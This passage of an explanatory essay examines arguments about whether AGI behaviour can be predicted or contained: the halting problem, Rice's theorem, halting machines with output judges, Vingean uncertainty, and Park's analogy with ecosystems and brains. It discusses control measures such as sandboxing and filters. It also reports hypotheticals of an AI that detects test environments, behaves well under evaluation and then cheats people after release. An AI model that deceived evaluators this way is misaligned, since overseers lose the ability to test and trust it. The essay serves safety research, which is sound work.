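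They call a process the *computational source* of its outputs if accurate predictors, however slow, must typically contain a step-by-step functional copy of it. They conjecture that this holds for a large class of processes. This is stronger than the lack of a shortcut, because it implies that even slow predictors typically can't work in a completely different way.

To make the claim exact, they take a Turing machine M and a universal machine U that reproduces M's outputs. U contains a copy of M if some function φ recovers M's successive states from U's:

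state of M at step t = φ(state of U at step τ(t)),

where τ(t) is the moment at which U has finished simulating step t. Textbook universal machines satisfy this with a very simple φ. But Krumm and Müller found three obstacles to extending it to all universal machines:

- Some machines are wasteful. One might compute an enormous prime number and then halt without printing anything. A universal machine could recognise this program and halt at once, so the conjecture has to leave such programs out.
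- A powerful φ can do the simulating itself. Let U be a clock that does nothing but count its own steps. A φ that reads the count t and runs M for t steps recovers every state of M, so the clock would qualify as containing a copy of every machine. This happens even if φ may take only as long as it needs to read its input, up to a constant factor.
- A very simple φ can miss a copy that is there. U could simulate M faithfully but encrypt all of M's memory except the one or two cells in use. Recovering M's state would then require breaking the encryption.

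They most recently proposed that φ should preserve structure, so that similar states of M correspond to similar states of U. They have no general definition of "similar" yet and leave the conjecture open.

If the conjecture is true and applies to an AGI, a program that reliably gave the AGI's exact outputs would contain a working copy of the AGI. Operators would therefore have to confine that program as carefully as the AGI itself. The conjecture covers only exact outputs, so it does not imply that a program that only predicts whether the AGI will send an email would need to contain a copy.

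### Proved, conjectured and open

Mathematicians have proved that:

- some computations have no large shortcut, though the known proofs rely on problems built for the purpose;
- no all-purpose predictor is much faster than an all-purpose simulator;
- predicting Rule 110 from arbitrary starting rows is P-complete;
- fixed-depth circuits can reproduce one pass through a transformer with logarithmic precision.

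They conjecture that:

- P and NC differ, so that P-complete problems have no fast parallel solution;
- Rule 30 and Rule 110 are irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense;
- accurate predictors typically contain a functional copy of what they predict.

For trained networks of the size of today's language models, nobody has proved that:

- finding the exact output takes nearly as much computation as running the network;
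- a long chain of reasoning has no much shorter route to the same answer;
- predicting a broad class of behaviour is as hard as predicting the exact output.

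## Arguments that an AGI's behaviour cannot be predicted

No theorem yet covers the trained networks in today's AI systems, so some writers argue from more general premises. They point out that a capable system could run any program, that it may be smarter than the people predicting it, or that it must deliberate before it decides. Most of these arguments support step 3, the claim that no method that takes little computation can establish the facts that matter for safety, and they don't depend on how much computation an AGI uses.

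### Harm and the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no procedure can reliably tell whether a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, will harm people. They start from the halting problem, whether a given program ever stops on a given input, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved undecidable in the 1930s. The argument then runs:

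1. Suppose an algorithm called Harm always reports correctly whether a program, run on a given input, will harm people.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that takes another program T and an input I. It runs T on I in isolation, where T can't affect anyone. If T stops, HaltHarm carries out a harmful action.
3. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so applying Harm to HaltHarm would solve the halting problem for every T and I.
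4. No algorithm can do that, so Harm can't exist.
5. A superintelligence must be able to run any program, and its input is as complex as the state of the world. Deciding whether it will do harm therefore runs into the same impossibility.

Steps 1 to 4 are a valid proof. Step 5 rests on an assumption, which Alfonseca and colleagues label as one.

They add that the result also follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable, where a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For instance, whether a program ever prints the word "yes" is undecidable. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the code is longer than 100 lines, which is easy to decide. It would apply to harmfulness if someone defined harmfulness exactly in terms of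 a program's outputs.

If the argument works, it also applies to a human-level AGI, because running an arbitrary program takes no special intelligence. Turing remarked that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca thinks nobody could fully control a human-level AGI either, and that he asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances.

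### One program and all programs

Jaime Sevilla and John Burden answered the paper in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They point out that Rice's theorem concerns a procedure that must work for every program, while developers want to know about one particular program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

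Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point with calculators. Someone could write a program that behaves like a calculator if some other program halts and misbehaves if it doesn't. So no algorithm can tell for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

Rice's theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Such a checker can be right every time it answers "safe", and developers could release only programs that it passes. They would reject some harmless programs, and the theorem doesn't settle whether any useful program would pass.

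Sevilla and Burden also reject step 5. Engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could simulate any program, but nobody calls people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe. Strictly speaking, they say, developers can meet this burden only for systems that can't run every program, which excludes language models with an external memory. They see no promising way to build a highly intelligent system that can't run every program.

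A universal system can still have limits that are easy to prove. The program that ends by lighting a green or a red lamp could first run any code a user enters, in isolation, and it would still never send an email. Universality makes some guarantees impossible, so developers have to ask whether the guarantee they need is among them.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could make the error rate in detecting harm arbitrarily small, though never zero. They note that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for all practical purposes, that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. But they doubt that anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence. The CSER reply grants that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk.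 Neither side's view of the practical risk follows from the theorem.

Some impossibility claims also set a very high standard for control. Haider defines complete control as being able to fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it always meets safety requirements, and argues that this is unattainable. Developers without complete control might still be able to prevent every outcome they fear.

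### What a time limit changes

The proof about HaltHarm relies on programs that may run forever. If HaltHarm has to stop after a million steps, anyone can find out what it does by simulating those steps in isolation. In general, any question about what a program does on a given input within a fixed time limit is decidable. The remaining difficulty is how much computation the check takes, to which the time hierarchy theorem applies.

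In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no verifier works for every AI model, and therefore propose that developers build systems that provably halt. They published the paper in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

The set-up includes a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, someone could run it on all 2^L inputs and have the judge assess each output, so whether the network ever produces an unacceptable output is decidable. But nobody could finish this check for inputs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, because there are roughly 10^301 of them.

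A less demanding method is to run the judge on each output as the network produces it and replace any rejected output with a harmless default. The system then never gives an output that the judge rejects. Nobody has to predict what the network will do, so this works even if the network is computationally irreducible. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the difficult part is writing the judge. It is trivial to write one that only checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1, but recognising whether a business plan will eventually hurt someone would require a great deal of knowledge about the world.

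The guarantee can fail when developers run a network in a loop, as they do when they turn a language model into an agent. Each pass still halts, but the loop might not, and the judge approved only single outputs. A counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps makes its behaviour decidable again. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of around 2^80 steps, or about 10^24, because they want the limit to be practical. A computer with one megabit of memory has about 2^1,000,000 possible states, so its behaviour is decidable only in theory. They stress that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned, but doesn't make it aligned.

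*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that restricting attention to finite machines doesn't help, because no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably across all finite hardware configurations. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. But this result is again about infinitely many cases, and a company releasing one system on one kind of hardware doesn't need a proof that covers computers of every size.

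### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) tries to derive unpredictability from autonomy. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it has internal states that its immediate surroundings don't fully determine, its internal logic helps generate its actions, and it can read from and write to its environment. The main theorem is that for any autonomous agent, some question about its future behaviour is undecidable.

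Azadi says the definition isn't circular, and the three conditions indeed don't mention universality or undecidability. But a robot vacuum cleaner that remembers which rooms it has cleaned seems to meet all three. Its memory and the flat are both finite, so it has finitely many possible situations, and every question about its behaviour is decidable.

The proof relies on an added assumption that the agent can achieve *arbitrary* goals, including imitating a universal computer by using the environment as an unlimited tape. The conclusion is therefore already contained in this assumption, though not in the definition. Azadi also holds that AI systems can't have genuine agency, however complex they are, so by Azadi's own account the theorem doesn't apply to AGI.

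### Predicting something smarter

Yampolskiy has a much shorter argument that doesn't use computability theory:

1. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
2. Suppose a person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

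The contradiction depends on the first premise. It disappears if we replace "superintelligence" with "human-level AGI", because a person who could predict all the system's decisions would be as smart as a human-level system, and people already are. Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and system. For a human-level AGI that difference is about zero, so by this rule it should surprise people about as much as they surprise each other.

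A human-level AGI might still be hard to predict, since two chess players of equal strength often surprise each other. An AGI that is human-level overall might also be far better than anyone at some tasks, and a version of the argument could apply to those tasks. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that advanced AI, including AGI, cannot be fully controlled, but that claim needs other arguments to support it.

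Step 3 is also doubtful for a superintelligence. A clerk with the system's complete code and unlimited time could work out each decision by hand without understanding any of them or being smart in the usual sense. These predictions would come far too late to be useful. At most, the proof shows that people can't predict a superintelligence by thinking the problem through as it does. The proof also doesn't cover every decision, since we can be confident that a superintelligence asked for the sum of 2 and 3 will answer 5 if it is trying to be accurate.

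*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* gives a version of the proof that allows for degrees of intelligence. More intelligent agents have better models of their environment, and their actions depend on those models. An observer has to account for an agent's model to predict its actions, and a less intelligent observer with a worse model supposedly can't do this.

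The essay considers the objection that the observer might make up for this with a faster or simpler method. It answers that intelligent agents are also under pressure to be efficient, and that artificial networks already run much faster than people. But the observer needs a good model of the agent, not a better model of the world. Someone who knows little medicine can predict that a doctor will treat a bacterial infection with antibiotics. The argument also relies on a difference in intelligence, so it doesn't apply if the observer and agent are equally intelligent.

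### Knowing who will win

In chess, predicting a win is much easier than predicting the moves that lead to it. Suppose a strong player can guess AlphaZero's next move half the time, and that each guess is independent. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is then 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. But the same player can predict that AlphaZero will beat a beginner and almost certainly be right.

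Predicting that AlphaZero will win is much easier than predicting its moves because many sequences of moves lead to a win. If the beginner does something unexpected, AlphaZero responds with different moves and still wins. The forecaster doesn't need to know which sequence will occur, only that the program is good at finding one that wins.

Yampolskiy discusses this as Vinge's Principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The principle is that a lower intelligence can't accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one. Anyone who designs an agent smarter than themselves therefore has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. A related term, "Vingean uncertainty", describes how an observer becomes less confident about a system's exact actions, but more confident about the outcome, as the system gets more intelligent. Yampolskiy thinks perfectly safe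 AI is impossible, but that developers can still make AI safer because some predictions about it remain possible.

Knowing a system's goal doesn't make every step it takes toward that goal predictable. A forecaster who expects AlphaZero to win a chess game can't tell whether it will sacrifice its queen, which would matter to someone who cared about the queen. An AGI that reliably achieved its goal could likewise cause damage along the way that nobody had thought to rule out.

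### What a trained system has learned

The chess forecast also depends on knowing that AlphaZero plays to win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that for an AGI this would beg the question. In their terms, the forecaster knows the system's utility function, which ranks outcomes by how strongly the system favours them. They consider three views of what a utility function is:

- *A summary of behaviour.* Rabbits like carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. On this view, knowing that an AGI doesn't want to hurt people already means knowing that it tends not to hurt them, so the goal can't be used to predict the behaviour.
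- *Something the system learns in training.* A robot that has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth might have learned to prefer red ground. Given a pot of red paint, it might paint the floor. To find out which goal it learned, developers have to predict what it will do outside the labyrinth.
- *Something engineers build in.* If they could do this, it would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it a technological fantasy. Developers train the most promising systems to reduce a measure of error, and knowing that measure says little about how a system will behave elsewhere.

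In a shorter essay, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn adds that developers can discover a chess program's goal by running it, but that this isn't an acceptable way to learn about a potentially dangerous AGI. He also argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, doesn't make the model more predictable, because nobody knows in advance whether its good behaviour will carry over to new situations.

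The objection is right that "it will pursue the goal we trained it for" is a prediction that needs evidence. People are confident in that prediction for AlphaZero because it trained on the same game it plays and they have seen it win. But an AGI would face situations its training didn't include.

But this is the problem of choosing realistic test cases, which is separate from how much computation each run takes. Even if the designers of the robot in the labyrinth could simulate a thousand of its decisions in a second, they would not foresee the effect of the paint if none of the simulations included any.

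Some predictions about a system don't require knowing its goal. One of Yampolskiy's sources notes that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. We can predict this from chemistry alone, whatever the agent is trying to do. Predictions about what a system can't do, given its surroundings, avoid Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection, although they may be hard to establish for an AGI connected to the internet.

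### Deliberation that can't be cut short

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also offer an argument that a particular AGI's behaviour cannot be predicted, which would avoid the weakness they find in the proof from the halting problem. This argument concerns any algorithm that predicts whether a system's actions will lead to outcomes in some target set, such as those in which nobody dies.

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
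2. If a safety-prediction algorithm exists for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent can use it to predict with certainty the results of deliberations that bear on whether it acts safely.
3. So no such algorithm exists.

They support the second premise with three further claims. A prediction algorithm for an AI system can predict the results of its safety-relevant deliberation (2.1). A sufficiently intelligent agent can use any computational mechanism that is sufficiently simpler than itself (2.2). A safety-prediction algorithm must be simpler than the system it applies to (2.3).

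They have no proof of the first premise but find it intuitively plausible. They think someone deliberating can learn the result of weighing their reasons only by weighing them. An outside observer with a perfect brain scan might predict whether someone will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but doing so would take far more computation than the choice itself. This argument amounts to applying the no-shortcut premise to an agent's own thinking, so it can't independently support that premise.

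Claim 2.1 doesn't distinguish between a decision and the class of outcomes it falls into. Suppose an AGI chooses meals for hospital patients, and an algorithm proves that it will never pick one containing something the patient is allergic to. The AGI can read the proof and still have to deliberate about which of the remaining meals is best. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that a real AGI would also deliberate about whether to respect allergies, and that the proof would make this deliberation pointless. But then the argument only shows that a provably safe system can't treat every question as open, and its developers would probably not regret that.

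Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider three other ways around their argument. One is for developers to settle for a prediction that holds with high probability. They concede that their argument doesn't rule this out, because people predict their own decisions this way all the time. Someone can be fairly sure, without thinking about it, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument therefore applies only to *provably* safe AI. Because the stakes are so high, however, they want any probabilistic forecast to come with a provable margin of error, and they know of no reliable method that provides one for systems likely to be generally intelligent. They also suspect that the good regulator theorem, a result from control theory, is an obstacle.

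Developers could instead build an AGI that can't run its own safety algorithm or can't read its own source code, which would block claim 2.2. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ad hoc, because nobody knows how to stop a flexible learner from learning one particular simple thing.

Finally, the safety algorithm might be more complex than the AGI, contrary to claim 2.3. They worry that such an algorithm might itself be a general intelligence, which would then need its own predictor, and they regard a "stupid but complex" predictor as pure stipulation. Yet the exhaustive check that Melo and colleagues describe is such a predictor. It applies a fixed test to every possible input, which takes immense computation but no intelligence. It would be hopelessly slow for an AGI, but it shows that a predictor can use far more computation than the system it checks without being intelligent, and that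 a safety check need not be a shortcut.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that if prediction turns out to be impossible, AI safety research should aim to minimise the risk that anyone builds a true AGI. Researchers would have to work out how to tell dangerous AI research from harmless research, and governments would have to suppress the dangerous kind. They compare this with limits on nuclear proliferation, and suggest that providers of computing power could screen for dangerous AI applications the way laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that none of the options is appealing, and they don't want the argument to discourage work on alignment.

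The policy follows from their view that developers must show an AGI to be safe before using it. By that standard, even an unproved argument that an AGI may be unpredictable is a decisive reason not to use it. Someone who accepts the standard can reach the same policy without any premise about deliberation, because nobody has shown an AGI to be safe. One commenter on Kuhn's shorter essay replied that most people working on alignment had long ago given up on guarantees.

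### Inevitable misalignment and competing AIs

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues start, like Alfonseca and colleagues, from computational universality, but draw the stronger conclusion that misalignment is inevitable. They argue that:

1. An AGI must be computationally universal. Weaker systems are predictable but can't express enough. Their example is Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no general multiplication.
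2. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system of sufficient power contains true statements that it can't prove.
3. As the AGI explores problems, it will meet such statements and have to decide by rules of thumb or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable outcomes.
4. Any system of constraints that people impose is itself incomplete, so no finite stack of controls can guarantee full alignment.

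The third step doesn't follow from the second. An AGI could follow the rule "if you find no proof within a thousand steps, answer 'I don't know'", which makes its response to an unprovable statement easy to predict. Incompleteness also guarantees only that some true statements lack a proof, and "this AGI will never send an email" may not be one of them.

An AGI could be aligned even if nobody could prove it. Mathematicians may be unable to prove a true statement, and a system may behave well for its whole working life without a proof that it would. The argument could at most show that a guarantee of alignment is impossible, which is a much weaker claim than that misalignment is "inevitable".

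Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard full alignment as unattainable, so they recommend a diverse population of competing AIs, a strategy they call agentic neurodivergence. This should prevent any single system from dominating and let people side with whichever agents are closest to human interests. They claim that if designers give the agents unrelated objectives, the probability of all of them turning harmful at once falls exponentially with the number of agents.

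If each of five agents has an independent 10% chance of turning harmful, the probability that all five do is 1 in 100,000. But the probability that at least one does is about 41%, so the strategy only works if the others can stop it. The chances also may not be independent, since agents trained on the same data could all have the same flaw. The proposal also describes the AIs' behaviour as irreducible, but relies on a coarse-grained prediction of how a population of them will behave.

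They tested the idea by having language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's LLaMA and Grok, debate ethical questions. One sample question was what would most effectively stop the exploitation of natural resources and animals, even if it required radical changes to human civilisation. In some debates a human expert challenged the models' ethical limits. In others, two small open models provoked them. Mistral-OpenOrca made aggressive or contrarian arguments, and TinyLlama proposed extreme solutions such as rule by AI.

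The researchers then measured how far each model's opinions shifted and who had influenced it. They also scored comments for alignment with human and ecological values:

score = 0.3 × (human alignment − human divergence) + 0.2 × (ecosystem alignment − ecosystem divergence).

Each score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar a comment is in meaning to a set of target texts. A high score therefore means that a model wrote something resembling an endorsement of those values, which is weak evidence about what it would do if it controlled real resources.

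Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues report that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, expressed a wider range of views than proprietary ones. They also found that interventions by people and by AI agents had different effects. These results concern how easily debate changes a model's stated opinions, and they can't confirm a theorem about universal systems. The researchers think the proprietary models' narrower range is most likely due to guardrails, the restrictions that companies build in to prevent unwanted answers. If so, developers gained some control over what these models say without having to predict each answer.

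## The analogy with brains and ecosystems

Peter Park reaches a similar conclusion without computability theory or a definition of intelligence. In *The limited upside of interpretability*, he compares large neural networks with ecosystems and brains, which scientists have long struggled to predict, and infers that developers will have the same trouble with an AGI. He argues that:

1. Large neural networks resemble biological systems more than they resemble anything in mathematics or physics. Park quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compares training to evolution because in both a simple process produces very complicated structures.
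2. Ecosystems are computationally irreducible, for three reasons that a group of ecologists gave in 2011.
3. The same three reasons probably apply to an AGI interacting with its environment.
4. The most efficient way to predict the AGI is therefore to run it in the exact environment where people will use it. Data about its internal workings provide no shortcut.

Park concludes that researchers with limited time probably can't use a network's internal workings to predict what it will do in situations they haven't tested. He grants that they might manage it with enough time and computation.

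### Why ecologists struggle to predict

The second step comes from Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011), in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*. They distinguish a system's intrinsic predictability, which is how well the best possible model could forecast it, from its realised predictability, which is how well existing models do. Better data and models can raise the second but not the first. They contend that irreducibility keeps the intrinsic predictability of many ecosystems low, for these reasons:

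- *Unknown relevant features.* Modellers can't list in advance which features of the environment will matter to a species, especially if the climate moves outside the range anyone has observed.
- *Complexity.* The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of species. Ten species form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. The interactions can also change in strength or direction, and their effects spread through the network.
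- *New possibilities.* Organisms create opportunities for other organisms. Trees, for example, made room for plants that grow on branches and animals that live among them.

Beckage and colleagues give invasive species as one example. They suggest that the only way to find out whether an introduced species will take over may be to watch what happens. Ecologists can often explain afterwards why a species took over, but they are poor at predicting which ones will.

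They argue for irreducibility but don't demonstrate it in any ecosystem. Their only worked examples are cellular automata, chiefly a three-colour rule that Wolfram calls code 1599. Changing one cell in its starting row gives a very different pattern within 100 steps, but this sensitivity doesn't show that the rule is irreducible, because Rule 90, which is reducible, has it too. From a single grey cell, the pattern seems to settle down shortly before step 9,000, and they doubt anyone could have predicted this without running the rule. At the end of the paper, they list establishing computational irreducibility among the remaining challenges.

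Two of the three reasons also seem to concern a lack of knowledge more than the absence of a shortcut. If nobody knows which features matter, or how two species that have never met will interact, nobody can write down the rule that the ecosystem follows. Rule 30, by contrast, is hard to predict even though we know its rule and starting row. A forest could be hard to predict now and still have a shortcut that someone who knew its rules could use. In the ecologists' terms, its realised predictability would then be low, but its intrinsic predictability might be high. The second reason, complexity, is closer to irreducibility, but a large computation can still have a shortcut.

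The poor forecasts have other explanations. Elliott-Graves (2023), in *Ecological Complexity*, attributes many of ecologists' difficulties to causal heterogeneity, which means that ecosystems behave differently at different places and times. What ecologists learn about one lake may therefore not hold for another. Elliott-Graves thinks ecologists have the tools to overcome these difficulties, which would be surprising if a hard limit on computation caused them.

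Beckage and colleagues also conjecture that predictions get worse as a system becomes more complex, but only up to a threshold, which may be quite low. They don't test this. If it held for neural networks, a human-level AGI might be no harder to predict than a much simpler network, but only because the simpler network would already be about as unpredictable as networks get.

Beckage and colleagues think some forecasts are possible even when a system is irreducible. An ecologist may not be able to predict which species of tree will fill a particular gap in a forest, but may still predict roughly what mixture of species the forest will contain. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Beckage and colleagues suspect that this averaging works less well for most ecosystems than for gases, because ecosystems have fewer parts and local interactions matter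 more.

A follow-up paper makes it harder to generalize from ecosystems to AI. *More complex complexity* (Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes three orders of irreducibility. In first-order systems, such as cellular automata and Turing machines, the rules and the set of possible states stay fixed. Biological systems are second-order because both change as organisms evolve. Human societies are third-order because people also imagine new possibilities and act on them. The paper suggests that coarse-grained prediction works best in first-order systems, where it loses the least information.

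A trained network running on a computer follows fixed rules, so this classification groups it with cellular automata rather than forests. Park could reply that he means the AGI together with its surroundings, which include human society. That is fair, but it moves the source of the unpredictability from the network to the world around it. The argument would then apply to any technology that people use in unforeseen ways, including the internet, which is the paper's own example of an invention that led to others.

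### The Human Brain Project

Park's main example is the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023. He writes that it failed because irreducibility set a hard limit on what it could achieve. He presents the project as a warning to the AI company Anthropic, which planned to study the circuits in large models, meaning the groups of connected parts that carry out particular steps of a computation.

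The project's founder, neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023), about 500 scientists took part but did not achieve this. The project expected €1 billion but received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU. The Human Brain Project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) gives the same total. Park's figure of $1.6 billion is more than twice as high.

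In 2014, during the project's first year, Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, and a network of 18 laboratories left. An open letter attacking the project's science and organisation soon had more than 800 signatures, Scientific American reported. A committee of 27 scientists then reviewed the dispute, and 25 of them agreed with the critics on almost every point.

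The review committee's criticisms concerned management and goals. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the committee objected to a few leading scientists holding so much power and called for breaking the planned simulation into smaller parts. The committee also told the project to pursue fewer objectives, choose ones it could achieve in the time available, and bring back cognitive neuroscience. In February 2015, the board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body.

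Park quotes the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who told the Guardian in 2014 that a larger simulation was "radically premature". Dayan predicted that the project would fail, and he was right about the simulation. But "premature" suggests that scientists did not yet know enough, which more research could change, whereas a hard limit on computation would remain however much they learned.

Irreducibility is also an odd explanation for this failure. It rules out shortcuts, but the project planned to build its simulation up from individual neurons, which is not a shortcut. If the brain is irreducible, a detailed simulation is the one method that should work. Park could answer that even this simulation would have left out most of the chemistry inside each cell, which might matter. The project never produced a complete simulation that could have tested this.

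The amount of computation did play some part. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) evaluated the project for the European Commission. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, they note that most researchers don't have the computing resources to simulate large models at the level of cells. But they also describe a method that needs much less computation because it models whole populations of neurons together.

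The project used coarser models of this kind for epilepsy. Researchers combined a patient's brain scans with a mathematical model to work out where seizures start, so that surgeons knew where to operate. A trial in 11 French hospitals recruited 356 people to test whether this improves surgical outcomes, but its results had not been published when the evaluation appeared. The project also produced a detailed atlas of the brain and tools that thousands of researchers use. Pipa and colleagues judged it a success overall, while accepting that nobody fully understands the human brain.

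The failure to simulate a brain is better evidence for a weaker claim, that explaining a complicated system from its smallest parts takes a long time. This can be true even of very small systems. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* cites a circuit of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic movements in a crustacean's stomach. Researchers know how these neurons connect, but after decades of work they still can't fully explain how the circuit produces its rhythm. Yet a programmer could generate the same rhythm in one line of code, so we can sometimes predict what a circuit does without understanding how it does it.

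### What researchers can do to a network but not to a brain

The comments under Park's post are mostly about whether the comparison with biology holds. One commenter, Erik, agreed that nobody can predict an AGI's exact actions without running it. But he thought researchers might be able to extract facts from the network with little computation and use them to make an important coarse-grained prediction, just as people can predict that a chess program will win.

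Erik gave the example of researchers who find a part of the network that seems to check whether the AI is still in a test environment. When they change that part's output so that the AI acts as though the test is over, it starts trying to cheat simulated people out of money. The researchers would then have learned something crucial without predicting any particular action. Erik called this story unrealistically optimistic, but he saw nothing in Park's argument that ruled it out.

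Another commenter, Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, listed advantages that AI researchers have over neuroscientists:

| | Neural network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring and basic operations | Known exactly | Known only in part |
| Learning method and training data | Known exactly | Largely unknown |
| Internal activity | Researchers can read all of it at once, without error | Researchers can record only a small fraction, with noise |
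| Repeating an experiment | On identical copies | On different animals with different histories |
| Altering one part | Precise and quick | Often imprecise, with unclear effects |

An experiment on a network can be as quick as loading it, changing something and looking at the results. A comparable experiment on mice may require months of training the animals before the first measurement. Beren also thought ordinary mismanagement and hype could explain the failed brain simulation, and pointed out that the rest of neuroscience had made steady progress.

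Park replied that these advantages would speed up the work only moderately, because researchers still wouldn't know the environment in which people would use the AGI. A model of its intentions might fit every environment they had tested and fail in the next one. He accepted that a system with separate, hand-designed parts would be easier to predict, but doubted that anyone could build an AGI that way.

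Park also argued that an intention to deceive may be simple to describe as behaviour but complicated inside the network. He compared the network to the genome. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, but it gave animals a drive for sex, which people can satisfy without having children by using contraception. Scientists discovered this mismatch almost entirely by observing behaviour. They still know little about which genes produce the drive, and Park expects an AI's intentions to be just as hard to find in its parameters.

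Beth, another commenter, objected that if people are irreducible and no simplified model of an irreducible system makes useful predictions, then we couldn't predict people from their goals and habits, yet we do so constantly. Park agreed completely and said he had meant that it is hard to identify someone's intentions from their brain alone. This is much narrower than the claim that there are no shortcuts for predicting an AGI, and it concerns the difficulty of research rather than the amount of computation a prediction takes.

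A reply to this exchange pointed out that Park sometimes asked for predictions *likely* to hold in new environments and sometimes for ones *guaranteed* to hold. Almost no science outside fundamental physics offers guarantees, but chemistry generalises to new conditions much better than ecology does. It is hard to know in advance whether interpretability will be more like chemistry or ecology.

Park recommends two approaches that don't depend on understanding the network. One is to impose simple limits, such as restricting the set of actions the AGI can take, and reason about them with game theory. He thinks simple models built on sound principles are the most likely to hold in new situations, though they predict only a few things. His example is Fisher's principle, which explains why most species produce about as many males as females. If females were scarce, parents who had more daughters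 would on average have more grandchildren, so daughters would become more common until the numbers evened out. The principle predicts a one-to-one ratio without any information about genes, but predicts nothing else about the animal.

Park also recommends making experiments safer by running an AGI in isolation, much as virologists study dangerous viruses in high-security laboratories. Erik replied that such tests may not reveal deception. An AI that intends to misbehave only after release will behave well in any test it recognises, so the testers would have to fool it. Park's own claim about exact environments strengthens this objection, because nobody can copy the whole world into a laboratory. Beren proposed combining the two methods by scanning the network for signs of deception while it runs in isolation.

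### Flies and language models since 2022

In his post, Park described progress towards an accurate causal model of the brain as marginal at best. Researchers have since made considerable progress with the fruit fly. A 2017 wiring diagram of the fly's motion-detection circuit had not settled which of two rival explanations of such circuits was right. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, started from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They then used machine learning to train a simulated network to detect motion, which filled in the unknown properties of the cells and synapses. The network's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 experimental studies.

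In the same year, Shiu and colleagues published *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, which describes a simulation of the fly's whole central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, which adds up incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When they switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding.

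These models simulate the network's activity step by step, so they don't show that a shortcut exists. But they leave out almost everything that happens inside a cell and still get some behaviour right, which suggests that a useful simulation needs much less detail than the brain contains. So far they have succeeded with simple responses such as feeding and grooming, and a human brain has almost 700,000 times as many neurons.

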